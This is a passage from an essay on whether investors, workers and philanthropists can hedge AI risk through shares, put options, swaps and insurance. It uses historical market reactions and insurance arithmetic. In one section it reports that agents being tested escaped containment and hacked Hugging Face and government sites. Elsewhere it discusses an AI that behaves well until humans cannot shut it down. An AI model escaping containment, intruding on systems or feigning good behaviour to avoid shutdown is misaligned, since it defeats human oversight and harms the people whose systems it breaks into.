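She might do better to own companies that use AI, possibly including her employer's competitors. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It measures 1,784 listed companies' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by how closely their share prices moved with weekly growth in the use of agents. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, growth in a company's job postings was 2.11% lower over the next six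 months and 3.20% lower over nine. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, the difference was 4.73%. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and statistically insignificant for senior ones.

Owning shares in the more exposed companies would therefore have given some protection against weaker hiring. But the differences are small, and Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised wages. Exposure is also relative, so a "highly exposed" company may be one whose shares fall less than others when the use of agents grows. The study covers companies across the economy, so it supports buying a broad index fund more than buying only AI developers.

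Governments could take the gains as well. If AI put millions of people out of work, tax revenue from wages would fall while AI profits rose, so AI shareholders would be an obvious group to tax. A government could also nationalize the companies, or dilute existing owners by demanding new shares at a low price. These risks are highest if AI causes mass unemployment, which is also when the worker needs her shares to pay off.

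### What if AI disappoints?

AI shares could also crash while workers are losing their jobs for ordinary reasons. In a crash like the Norwegian oil fund's "AI correction" scenario, many companies would probably lay people off. A worker who had moved her savings into AI shares would then lose more than if she had not tried to hedge.

Whether AI shares hedge an investor's income depends on her occupation. A translator may have little to fear from an AI crash, because weaker AI would help protect her job. Someone who builds data centers depends on AI spending for her wages, so AI shares would add to her risk.

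### Whether the price already includes the hedge

A hedge may be too expensive even if it works. If other investors have already bid up AI shares because they fear for their incomes, those shares should earn less on average than other shares, as they do in Chen's model.

Shares with more exposure to AI have recently earned higher returns than those with less. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. The most exposed fifth beat the least exposed fifth by an average of 0.604 percentage points a week, or more than 30 points a year. When weeks in which leading developers released new models were excluded, the gap was still 0.343 points a week.

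AI shares would have high returns while investors were adding the hedging premium to the price. In Chen's model without extinction, if investors raise their estimate of the annual chance of a jump from 0.1% to 1%, AI shares gain about 155% and other shares about 36%. Those gains go to people who already own the shares, and later buyers get lower returns unless a jump comes. Borri and colleagues caution that their data cover an early, fast-moving period, and that investors may instead have been learning which companies AI will help. Just over two years of returns is too little to tell these explanations apart.

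### Taxing the winners instead

A government could partly replace the missing market by paying displaced households after the event. In Chen's version, the government taxes a fraction τ of AI owners' consumption and wastes a fraction δτ of the revenue. If τ is 30% and δ is 0.9, it wastes 27% of the revenue.

The paper applies this tax to an extreme jump in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls by 95%. The household's consumption halves without transfers, but with the tax it rises to 3.5 times its old level, because even a wasteful government has much more to distribute.

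The paper presents explosive growth as the case in which transfers become effective, but its formula implies that they can also be effective with less growth. In the smaller jump, where total consumption rises by 50%, the same wasteful tax leaves a household that began with 70% of consumption about 5% richer than before. Without the tax, it would be 25% poorer.

Transfers can reach people who own no shares, and nobody has to guess which companies will win. They would also lower the price of AI shares today, since households would need them less as a hedge. But households have to trust a future government to tax people who have just become extremely rich and who may be able to move their companies abroad. Legislators could pass the tax in advance, as the paper suggests, but later legislators could repeal it.

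### Mission hedging

Some philanthropists have a different reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, researchers have less time to make it safe, so a dollar spent on safety research may do more good. A fund that owns AI shares would probably have more money to spend in that case. This strategy is called mission hedging, and the same reasoning would lead a climate charity to own oil shares.

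According to *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, mission hedging can in theory always do more expected good than seeking the highest return. In practice, a philanthropist needs a suitable investment and must be confident in her choice of cause, because she ties her money to it. The essay describes AI safety as one of the two most promising applications.

To see how much the hedge is worth, let F be the size of the fund and k the good that each dollar does, both scaled so that their average is 1. The expected good is then

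E[F·k] = 1 + ρσ_Fσ_k,

where σ is the volatility of each and ρ is the correlation between them. If AI shares have a volatility of 25%, the value of a dollar has a volatility of 10%, and the correlation is 0.2, the last term is 0.005. The philanthropist should then give up at most half a percentage point of return for the hedge. With a volatility of 20% for the value of a dollar and a correlation of 0.5, she could give up 2.5 points.

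In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Michael Dickens made a fuller calculation using data up to 2022. His estimates of the volatility of AI progress, based on industry revenues, test scores and forecasts, ranged from about 4% to 20%. He assumed that the value of a dollar to AI safety rises in proportion to AI progress.

Dickens found that an index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500. He thought that even a carefully chosen portfolio could reach at most about 0.5.

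Dickens compared the hedge with diversified portfolios that used borrowed money to match its risk. If AI progress had a volatility of 20%, the hedge was better than a portfolio of global shares and bonds at a correlation of 0.25 or more. At a volatility of 10%, the correlation had to be at least 0.5. Under all his assumptions, the hedge did worse than a portfolio of shares with traits that he expected to bring higher returns. In another version of the model, in which the fund simply grows until transformative AI arrives, no plausible inputs favored hedging. He put a 70% chance on the conclusion that AI safety donors should not move more money into such a hedge.

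Dickens's argument depends on borrowing. At the same level of risk, a diversified portfolio with borrowed money has a higher expected return than a concentrated one without it. He assumed that the investor could borrow at 2%, which would be hard to match now. He also accepted that investors who can't borrow should probably do some mission hedging. Many charities and small donors can't borrow, so his conclusion is much weaker for them.

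Dickens acknowledged that the assumption about how much good a dollar does is also uncertain. Faster AI progress makes safety research more urgent, but it could also leave too little time to hire researchers and finish the work. If a fund doubles in value three months before a catastrophe, the extra money may be of no use.

The available investments have improved since 2022. Dickens noted that AI was only a small part of Google's business and that few companies worked only on AI. A philanthropist can now buy Anthropic shares, which may follow AI progress more closely, but they haven't traded long enough for anyone to measure this.

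Some donors already own far more AI shares than a hedge would require. *Most donors get risk wrong* describes AI shareholders who give to rigorously tested charities while keeping their wealth in a single stock, and notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July. Even a donor who accepts the case for mission hedging should spread her money across several AI companies. If she owns only one and it fails while its rivals make rapid progress, she will have little to give just when AI is advancing quickly.

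## Trading on warning signs before a catastrophe

A worker who buys AI shares gains if AI succeeds, but those shares would do her little good after an AI disaster. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect a disaster should short the market, which means holding something that gains value when share prices fall. He argues that investors would become alarmed and prices would drop before extinction, so these people would still have time to sell at a profit.

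Cowen describes a cheap hedge in his Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He would spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way, and keep the rest of the portfolio in shares. If no disaster comes, the buyer can think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy. Cowen says few if any people worried about AI do this, perhaps because "deep down" they sense that it won't turn out so badly.

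For the trade to work, the danger must become visible before it is too late, and investors must then decide that shares are worth less. The option's owner needs time to collect and use her gains. She must also be able to afford the position until the warning arrives.

### Would there be a warning?

An engineered pandemic would unfold over weeks or months, and so might a series of worsening AI accidents. Cowen believes that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include moments of "great worry and catastrophe" when the owner of a put could cash in. But some of the people who fear AI most think a capable system would know that humans could shut it down, and would behave well until humans no longer could. In that case, investors would have no warning signs to trade on.

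Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, at first thought this reply was wrong but came to agree that someone who can't tell what will happen or when has very little to bet on. But he has a good objection to people who expect a slower catastrophe and still decline the trade. Investors usually profit from an unpopular opinion when others come to share it. People who believe AI is dangerous but refuse to bet on it must therefore think that nobody else will be convinced until everyone is dead, which is an odd belief for those who are trying to convince the public.

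Even a clear warning might not lower share prices. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen was answering, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly to buy, with suggestions including Nvidia shares and call options on index funds, which gain if the market rises quickly. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

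Cowen calls such purchases "easy bets", because shares usually earn a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong about AI. He has a point, since buying Nvidia shows that someone expects powerful AI, but not whether she expects it to be dangerous. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the two views lead to the same portfolio. But people who worry about AI may still be sincere, because owning shares is the right trade if they expect several very profitable years followed by a sudden end.

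The trade therefore suits people who expect an intermediate outcome, in which AI does visible damage, share prices fall, and most people live for at least a few more months. Examples include an industry shutdown and a survivable catastrophe.

### Puts, shorts, swaps and cyber-security shares

*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an Economist article from September 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times, responds to Cowen's challenge by looking for positions a worried investor could hold. It suggests buying credit default swaps on regional banks' debt, because hackers often target finance and smaller firms are more vulnerable. It also points to cyber-security shares, which have already risen on fears of AI-enabled hacking. It calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable".

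An investor who shorts AI shares borrows them and sells them. She pays a lending fee and any dividends, and her broker holds collateral. Her possible loss has no limit. If she shorts $10,000 of an AI developer's shares and they rise by 150%, as in the displacement example earlier, she loses $15,000. Her broker will also demand more collateral as the price rises, so she may have to close the position long before the crash she expected.

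The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium, say $20,000 (2%) to insure $1 million of a regional bank's bonds. If the bank defaults and bondholders recover 40% of their money, the swap pays $600,000, so the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of default is about 3.3% a year. The buyer could also sell the swap at a profit if investors began to fear a default. However, dealers sell these contracts mainly to institutions, and the swap would pay nothing if a government rescue repaid the bondholders.

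Cyber-security shares have no premium or expiry date, but they can be very expensive. According to the Economist article, CrowdStrike's share price had more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times forecast earnings. If investors would pay only 50 times those earnings, the shares would lose about three-quarters of their value without any catastrophe.

| Trade | Company disaster | Industry shutdown | Displacement | Survivable catastrophe | Cost of holding |
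|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts on a share index | Almost nothing, since the index barely moves | Pay if the index falls far enough | Probably expire worthless | Pay if exchanges reopen and the clearing house is solvent | The premium, every year |
| Short position in AI shares | Gains on the failed developer, may lose on rivals | Gains | May lose more than the sum shorted | Gains, if the broker is solvent | Lending fee, dividends and collateral |
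| Swaps on regional banks | Nothing | May gain if the banks lent to data centers | May gain if jobless borrowers stop repaying | Gain unless the seller fails or the state rescues the banks | The premium, every year |
| Cyber-security shares | May gain if a security failure caused it | Uncertain, since a ban on AI agents would remove a reason to buy protection | May gain as companies use more agents | Probably fall with the market | No fee, but a high purchase price |

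None of these trades would pay out after human extinction. An investor with a few million dollars could ask a bank for a custom contract. Krishnan imagines a swap whose buyer pays premiums indefinitely and collects if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. This would solve the problem of expiry dates, but he expects it to be complicated and expensive, and the buyer would collect only if the bank survived the catastrophe.

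An investor could also bet on politics by buying a contract that pays if the government halts data center construction. The contract would gain value in an industry shutdown, and if she believes that AI is deadly, a halt also makes her more likely to be alive to spend the money. The bet has the opposite problem from a bet on extinction, since it pays when the danger has receded. It would be a good hedge for someone whose job or shares depend on AI.

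### The cost of ten years of puts

A one-year put on a broad share index illustrates the cost of Cowen's proposal. Its strike price (the price at which the put's owner may sell) is 30% below the index's current level. Market quotes change every day, so this example assumes that the put costs $1 for every $100 of shares. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard model for option prices, gives that price if volatility is 29%, the interest rate is 4% and the dividend yield is 1.2%.

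An investor who spends $5,000 a year can then cover $500,000 of shares. If the index falls by 53% before the put expires, as in the Norwegian oil fund's stress test, shares that were worth $100 are worth $47, and the put lets her sell them for $70. It pays $23 for each dollar she spent on it, or $115,000 in total.

She buys a new put every year for ten years and stops after the first crash. Let q be the chance of such a crash in any year. The chance that she is still buying in year t is (1 − q)^(t−1), and this factor multiplies both her expected cost and her expected payout for that year. It therefore cancels, and ignoring interest she breaks even when

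23q = 1,

so q is about 4.3%, however many years she continues. Over ten years, this is a 36% chance of at least one crash. Shallower crashes have to be much more likely for the puts to break even.

| Fall in the index before expiry | Payout on $5,000 of puts | Break-even chance per year | Chance of at least one such crash in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50,000 | 10% | 65% |
| 53% | $115,000 | 4.3% | 36% |
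| 69% | $195,000 | 2.6% | 23% |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk comes to about 1.05% a year. Suppose half of those catastrophes would give a visible warning, and in half of these cases the index would fall by 53% early enough for puts to pay off. The probability of AI causing such a crash would then be about 0.26% a year, which is worth six cents for each dollar spent on puts.

The put pays out no matter what causes the crash, so AI doesn't have to account for the whole 4.3%. If ordinary panics and recessions accounted for 2.5%, AI would need to add only 1.8%. This supports Cowen's answer to people who say markets are bad at pricing remote risks. He replies that if sellers have ignored AI, puts are cheap and there is all the more reason to buy them.

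The break-even probability is also lower if a crash would make the investor poorer. If her γ is 4 and the crash cuts her consumption by a quarter, each dollar from the put is worth about 3.2 times as much to her, so she breaks even at about 1.4% a year instead of 4.3%. But then the 2.5% chance of an ordinary crash would justify the put on its own, whatever she thought about AI. Whether someone buys puts depends heavily on how much she fears being poorer and whether she could hold fewer shares instead, so declining to buy them is weak evidence that she doesn't believe in the danger.

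The calculation assumes that the whole fall happens within the life of one put. If the index drops from 100 to 75 by the expiry date and reaches 47 a few months later, the first put expires worthless. Its replacement has a strike of 52.5, so it pays 5.5 instead of 23, and it costs more because sellers are now nervous. A boom before the crash also reduces the payoff. If the index first rises to 120 and then loses 53%, it ends at 56.4 and the put pays 13.6.

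However, she doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. If the index has fallen by 20% after six months and volatility has risen to 45%, the put is worth about $4.90 by the same formula, even though the index is still above the strike. She could then sell it for almost five times what she paid. Cowen's plan depends on selling at times like this, before prices recover.

### Share prices after the incidents of 2026

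In 2026 investors had several warnings to react to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, after more of its agents tried to enter government websites, OpenAI halted training of its latest models and then canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Cyber-security shares rose, but much of the rise came before the Hugging Face breach or had other possible causes. The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks* reports that a basket of these shares chosen by Goldman Sachs had roughly doubled since early April, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. That was about three months before anyone knew of the breach. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost $1 trillion in July, but a monthly total can't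 show whether the breach contributed.

Around 10 August, shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 5%, and shares in two smaller security companies, Tenable and Rubrik, rose by more than 7%. The pseudonymous reporter Darth Sahara (2026), in *Акции кибербезопасности обновили рекорды*, attributes this to expected spending on protection against AI agents. The reporter also says that Palo Alto's share price passed a new forecast from analysts within a day, so the forecast may have encouraged buyers too.

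In mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stronger safeguards, and security companies led the Nasdaq-100 for the week. Asianet Newsable's *ZS, CRWD, PANW Stock In Focus* describes investors moving money out of chipmakers and into security companies. That would fit investors being frightened by the warnings, but they also sell chipmakers to take profits after a long rise. Not every security company had gained since January, either. CrowdStrike had doubled, while its competitor Zscaler was down 13%.

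The clearest example came on Monday, 28 September, when OpenAI canceled the release, a few days after halting the training. Palo Alto gained 4.6%, Zscaler 3.3% and CrowdStrike 2.8%, while the wider technology market was weak. But Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains As Nvidia's AI Agent Safety Push* (2026) gives two other reasons for buying that day. Nvidia announced a security platform for AI agents with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto among its partners, and the brokerage BTIG raised its price target for Palo Alto from $404 to $425. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had also recently reported rapid revenue growth.

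Economists usually separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that from its return on the day of the news, and check whether the remainder is unusually large. If CrowdStrike has a volatility of 45% a year, its price moves by about 2.8% on a typical day (45% divided by the square root of 252 trading days). By that measure, its gain on 28 September was ordinary. Palo Alto gained more, but it also had the most company news. There were too few incidents, and too much else was happening, to say how much of the rise came from fear of AI.

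Even if fear explained all of the gains, they would not show that investors expected a catastrophe. Investors could have bought for the same reason if they expected more hacking, then more spending to prevent it, in an otherwise normal economy. Two months later, Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range. So far, warnings about AI have not produced the deep fall in the whole market that Cowen's puts need to pay off.

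An essay about job losses may have had a larger immediate effect on share prices than any of the security incidents. The essay, published earlier in 2026 by the firm Citrini Research, was a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI replaces office workers, who then stop spending. Software and payments shares lost more than $200 billion in a day and IBM fell by 13%, according to Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome*. If the memo caused the fall, investors can be frightened by a story before any damage is done, as Cowen's argument requires. But in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman was unsure that it had. The losses were also concentrated in companies that AI might replace, so an index put would have gained little.

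### Bond prices before August 1914

*Earning from History?*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2008), uses financial prices to study how well investors foresaw the two world wars. London was the largest capital market in 1914, and its investors were among the best-informed people in the world. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and five weeks later most of Europe's great powers were at war.

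Consols were British government bonds that paid interest and had no repayment date. Dividing £2.50 by each weekly yield Ferguson collected gives that week's price for a consol paying £2.50 a year.

| Date in 1914 | Yield on British consols | Implied price | Yield on Austrian bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3.38% | £74.0 | 4.71% |
| 3 July | 3.31% | £75.5 | 4.65% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | £76.0 | 4.94% |
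| 24 July | 3.33% | £75.1 | 5.00% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | £70.4 | 5.13% |

Consols were worth more three weeks after the assassination than in early June. Almost all of their fall came in the last week of July, when they lost about 6%. Austrian bond yields jumped earlier, in the week before 17 July, but other markets hardly moved until the final week.

By then there was little time left to trade. Vienna closed its stock exchange on 27 July, the rest of continental Europe had followed by the 30th, and London and New York closed the next day. London stayed shut until January 1915, and New York didn't allow unrestricted trading until April. The British government also postponed most debt payments. An investor who had bet against British shares would have been right, but London shares were down only 7% for the year when trading stopped, and she might have waited months for her money.

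An investor who could wait would have done better. By 1920, consols had lost 46% after inflation, and British shares 27%. The price of gold in pounds rose to 37% above its 1913 level. Financial hedges against the First World War existed because Britain, its courts and its exchanges survived, but they paid mostly during and after the war, and very little before it.

Investors in the 1930s reacted sooner. German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935, four years before the war. Ferguson argues that investors remembered 1914, and tentatively suggests that such memories last about 25 years. In an earlier article, *Political risk and the international bond market*, he found that political events affected London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. AI investors have no earlier AI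 catastrophe to remember, so 1914 seems the closer comparison.

### Share prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis

The danger was public during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy announced on television on October 22, 1962, that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war before they reached an agreement on October 28.

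In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) studied daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the Cuban missile crisis. They found a statistical break in American returns on 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy's speech. But American shares had fallen further on some days in May and June of that year, and Canadian shares had eleven worse days between 1960 and 1965. In one of their models, the crisis lowered returns by almost 0.4 percentage points a day, or about 3.4% over its nine trading days.

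Burdekin and Siklos also estimated that greater uncertainty lowered the worst 1% of American daily returns by about one percentage point, compared with 0.4 points for the worst 10%. They take this as evidence that the crisis did frighten investors. But the estimate for the worst 1% is only weakly significant, and their measure of uncertainty uses just three days of returns at a time.

Traders would have had very little time to profit from the Cuban missile crisis. Stocks fell 2.67% on the news of the Soviet buildup and rose 3.22% the next day, more than recovering the loss, according to Novel Investor. The Dow Jones index lost only 1.2% over the 13 days of the crisis and gained 10% in the rest of the year, according to Fortune (2022). A put with a strike 30% below the market would probably have risen in price for a day or so and then expired worthless. Gold was no better as a hedge, since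 governments held its price near $35 an ounce. Time magazine reported then that gold had reached $35.175, its high for the year.

Investors may have stayed calm because they thought war was unlikely, or because they saw no point in selling if they wouldn't survive a war to spend the money. Burdekin and Siklos favor a version of the second explanation and note that there was no obvious way to hedge. Share prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The evidence also comes from a catastrophe that was averted, and investors might have sold much more if the crisis had lasted another week.

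France and Poland were defeated early in the Second World War and faced the end of their independence, yet Burdekin and Siklos cite research showing that the two countries' main share indexes fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks. A put with a strike 30% below the peak would therefore have paid nothing.

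## Why insurers cannot cover the largest AI losses

Unlike a put option, insurance doesn't depend on share prices, but it gives an AI developer's shareholders only limited protection.

### What a liability policy does for shareholders

Liability insurance pays the people a company has harmed, up to a limit. Let E be the developer's equity (what it owns minus what it owes), L the damages a court awards against it, and C the policy's limit. Ignoring the premium, the shareholders together lose

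min(E, max(L − C, 0)).

The loss can't exceed E because of limited liability. Suppose a developer has equity of $80 billion and $300 million of cover.

| Damages | Insurer pays | Shareholders lose | Creditors and victims go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $300 million | $4.7 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $300 million | $80 billion | $19.7 billion |

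If the damages are $100 billion, shareholders lose everything with or without the policy, and the insurer's $300 million only reduces the victims' unpaid losses. Shareholders therefore have little financial reason to buy cover against damages far larger than the company is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

The formula also counts only damages the developer owes. If Congress banned advanced AI after a competitor's accident, the developer could lose most of its market value without being sued, and its liability insurer would owe nothing.

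| Policy | What it pays for | What an AI shareholder gets |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation | Her company keeps money it would otherwise owe, up to the limit |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses when a product or service fails | The same |
| Cyber | Costs of hacking and data breaches, often including lost income | Her company recovers part of its costs |
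| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's managers, and often investors' claims against the company | Perhaps part of a settlement, if the managers misled her |
| Her own life insurance | Her death | Nothing herself, but her heirs collect |

None of these policies compensates an investor for a fall in the market. Directors' and officers' insurance comes closest, because it may cover investors' claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do, according to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026). But she would have to show that someone misled her, which would be difficult if the prospectus had warned of what happened.

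### Five conditions for insuring a risk

Insurers can cover house fires cheaply for five reasons. There are millions of similar houses, and fires in different cities are largely unrelated. Insurers know from decades of claims how often houses burn. The loss on each house is limited to the cost of rebuilding it, and few owners want to burn down their own homes.

A risk is generally easiest to insure when there are many similar exposures, losses are bounded and mostly independent, someone can estimate the odds, and the insured has limited influence over the outcome. Insurers can often work around one missing condition by charging more or covering less, but this is much harder when several are missing.

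Insurers can spread risk across the many thousands of businesses that use AI in similar ways, and those businesses' losses so far look like ordinary commercial claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot invented, and how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary contained a false claim that the state had sued the company. But only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so an insurer can't spread the risk of one across thousands of others.

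The businesses that use AI mostly depend on the same few models, so their losses may not be independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that would produce thousands of claims at once.

No insurer has ever paid for an AI catastrophe, so there are no past claims from which to estimate the odds. Data on smaller AI claims goes out of date quickly because a developer may replace its main model several times during a one-year policy. Last year's chatbot errors may be a poor guide to the losses from an agent that can move money or run code.

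An insurer can cap its loss by writing a limit into the policy. With a limit of $500 million, it owes $500 million whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $500 billion. The limit makes the risk insurable, but in the $500 billion disaster the policy leaves victims with $499.5 billion of uncovered harm.

Insurance gives an AI developer less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The developer still decides how long to test a model, when to release it and what to let it do, but the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers normally respond with inspections and with deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays. But an insurer would need rare expertise to judge whether a new model is safe, and even the developer may not know. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's admission that developers "cannot fully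 control any given output or behavior".

Losses from a chatbot that gives one company's customers bad advice meet most of these conditions fairly well. If a frontier model helped someone cause a pandemic, the losses would meet none of them, except that the insurer could cap its own loss.

### A thousand policies and one shared failure

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 billion each, and every policy has a 0.1% chance a year of a full loss. On average the insurer pays

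1,000 × 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 billion a year.

This average is the same whether the losses are independent or all happen together. What changes is how far a single year can differ from it. If n is the number of policies, p the chance of a loss and L the limit, the standard deviation for independent losses is

L√(np(1 − p)) ≈ $1 billion.

If one shared failure hits every customer, it is

nL√(p(1 − p)) ≈ $32 billion.

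If losses are independent, the insurer pays nothing in about 37% of years and $1 billion in another 37%. It owes more than $5 billion in about one year in 1,700, so a $5 billion reserve would almost always be enough. If losses come from a shared failure, the insurer owes nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 trillion in the other year.

Ordinary solvency tests can miss this danger. European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. If an insurer's only possible loss came from a one-in-1,000-year failure, its one-in-200-year loss would be zero, and it would pass the test with no capital.

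The insurer needs far more capital to be able to pay all claims in every case, and its investors expect a return on that capital. If they want eight percentage points a year more than the reserve earns in safe bonds, a $5 billion reserve for independent losses costs $0.4 billion a year. The insurer must also cover $1 billion of expected claims, so it must charge about $1.4 million per policy. For a shared failure, a $1 trillion reserve costs $80 billion a year, and the premium rises to $81 million per policy, which is 81 times each customer's expected loss.

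Real AI losses would fall between these extremes, but even a little dependence makes an insurer's total losses much more variable. Suppose nine-tenths of each policy's risk is independent and one-tenth comes from a shared failure, which therefore has a 0.01% chance of happening each year. The standard deviation is then about $10 billion, ten times the figure for fully independent losses, and the insurer would still owe $1 trillion about once in 10,000 years.

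Selling more policies doesn't help an insurer cover a failure that hits all its customers at once. Twice as many customers would mean twice the premiums, but the loss from such a failure would also double, to $2 trillion.

### How much money insurers have

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take on part of their largest losses, so reinsurers' capital is a rough measure of what the industry can pay after a very large disaster. The rating agency AM Best projected that the reinsurance industry would enter 2026 with about $540 billion of traditional capital and $120 billion from insurance-linked securities, which let other investors take on insurance risks. Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn* reports that in August AM Best projected a record total of $705 billion for 2026. Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth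 Ahead of 2027* (2026) gives a higher figure of $800 billion.

Even the highest count of reinsurance capital is $200 billion short of the $1 trillion in the example. Insurers that sell directly to customers have capital of their own, so reinsurance capital isn't a strict ceiling. But all this money already backs other policies. Insured losses from catastrophes worldwide have exceeded $100 billion in each of the six years to 2025. Reinsurers can use the same dollar to back policies on Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because both rarely happen in the same year. If an AI catastrophe used up the capital, there might be none left to pay Florida homeowners after the next hurricane.

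Insurers are wary of smaller AI risks even though the industry has spare capital. AM Best describes reinsurers as searching for ways to use their capital, and reinsurance rates fell by 10% to 20% at the renewals on 1 January 2026. Under these conditions, insurers would normally welcome a new kind of customer. Their caution about AI suggests that the main obstacles are that the odds of a loss are unknown and that many policies could pay out at once.

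### What insurers exclude and what they sell

According to CBS News, Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all". Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic of correlated losses and the little that outsiders know about developers' existing cover both support these.

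The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for claims, and Anthropic was already using internal funds to help pay its settlement.

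Self-insurance leaves the loss with shareholders, but it may be sensible for moderate claims. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale, according to thezvi. A company with that much cash can pay a $500 million claim itself and avoid paying for an insurer's profit margin. It needs outside insurance mainly for losses of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which insurers are least able to cover. Anthropic has also promised to spend several times as much as it had on hand on computing power, so less of the cash is available for claims than the total suggests.

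Some businesses that use AI may already have cover without knowing it. Older policies often don't mention AI, so a general liability policy might pay for harm caused by a chatbot just as it would for harm caused by an employee. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. It worries them because they never charged for it and don't know how much of it they have provided.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced forms that remove this cover. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes the broadest form, which excludes injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes two narrower forms, one that excludes only defamation and similar harms and another that excludes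 injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

Insurers don't have to use these forms. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, argues that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies with regulators across 49 states, though this figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. It says insurers have made limited use of the exclusions so far, and that older exclusions for cyber incidents or professional services are a bigger worry for now.

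The large insurers AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to AI Central. Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could exclude claims against almost any company that uses modern software. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option to use them later.

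These exclusions could expose developers to more lawsuits, because a business whose insurer refuses to pay for an AI error has more reason to sue the company that built the model. If thousands of businesses sued over the same fault, the losses would move from many insurance policies to one developer and its shareholders.

Other insurers sell policies written specifically for AI, but these have gaps too. Some cover only a model that the customer named in advance, and only when it is used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which on a strict reading could rule out every large language model. Policies also differ in how they define AI. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check that a policy covers both the systems they use today and the more autonomous ones they might adopt before it expires.

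Insurers first paid for hacking losses under existing policies, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate cyber insurance. National Law Review expects AI insurance to follow the same path. This seems likely for chatbot errors and failed software agents, because insurers can learn from a steady flow of moderate claims. But a single catastrophe might bankrupt them before they could learn from it.

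### Estimating odds without past losses

Insurers have some experience pricing events that have never happened. The US Treasury, which shares terrorism losses with insurers through a federal program, asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one recent scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked insurers for the likely cost of property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

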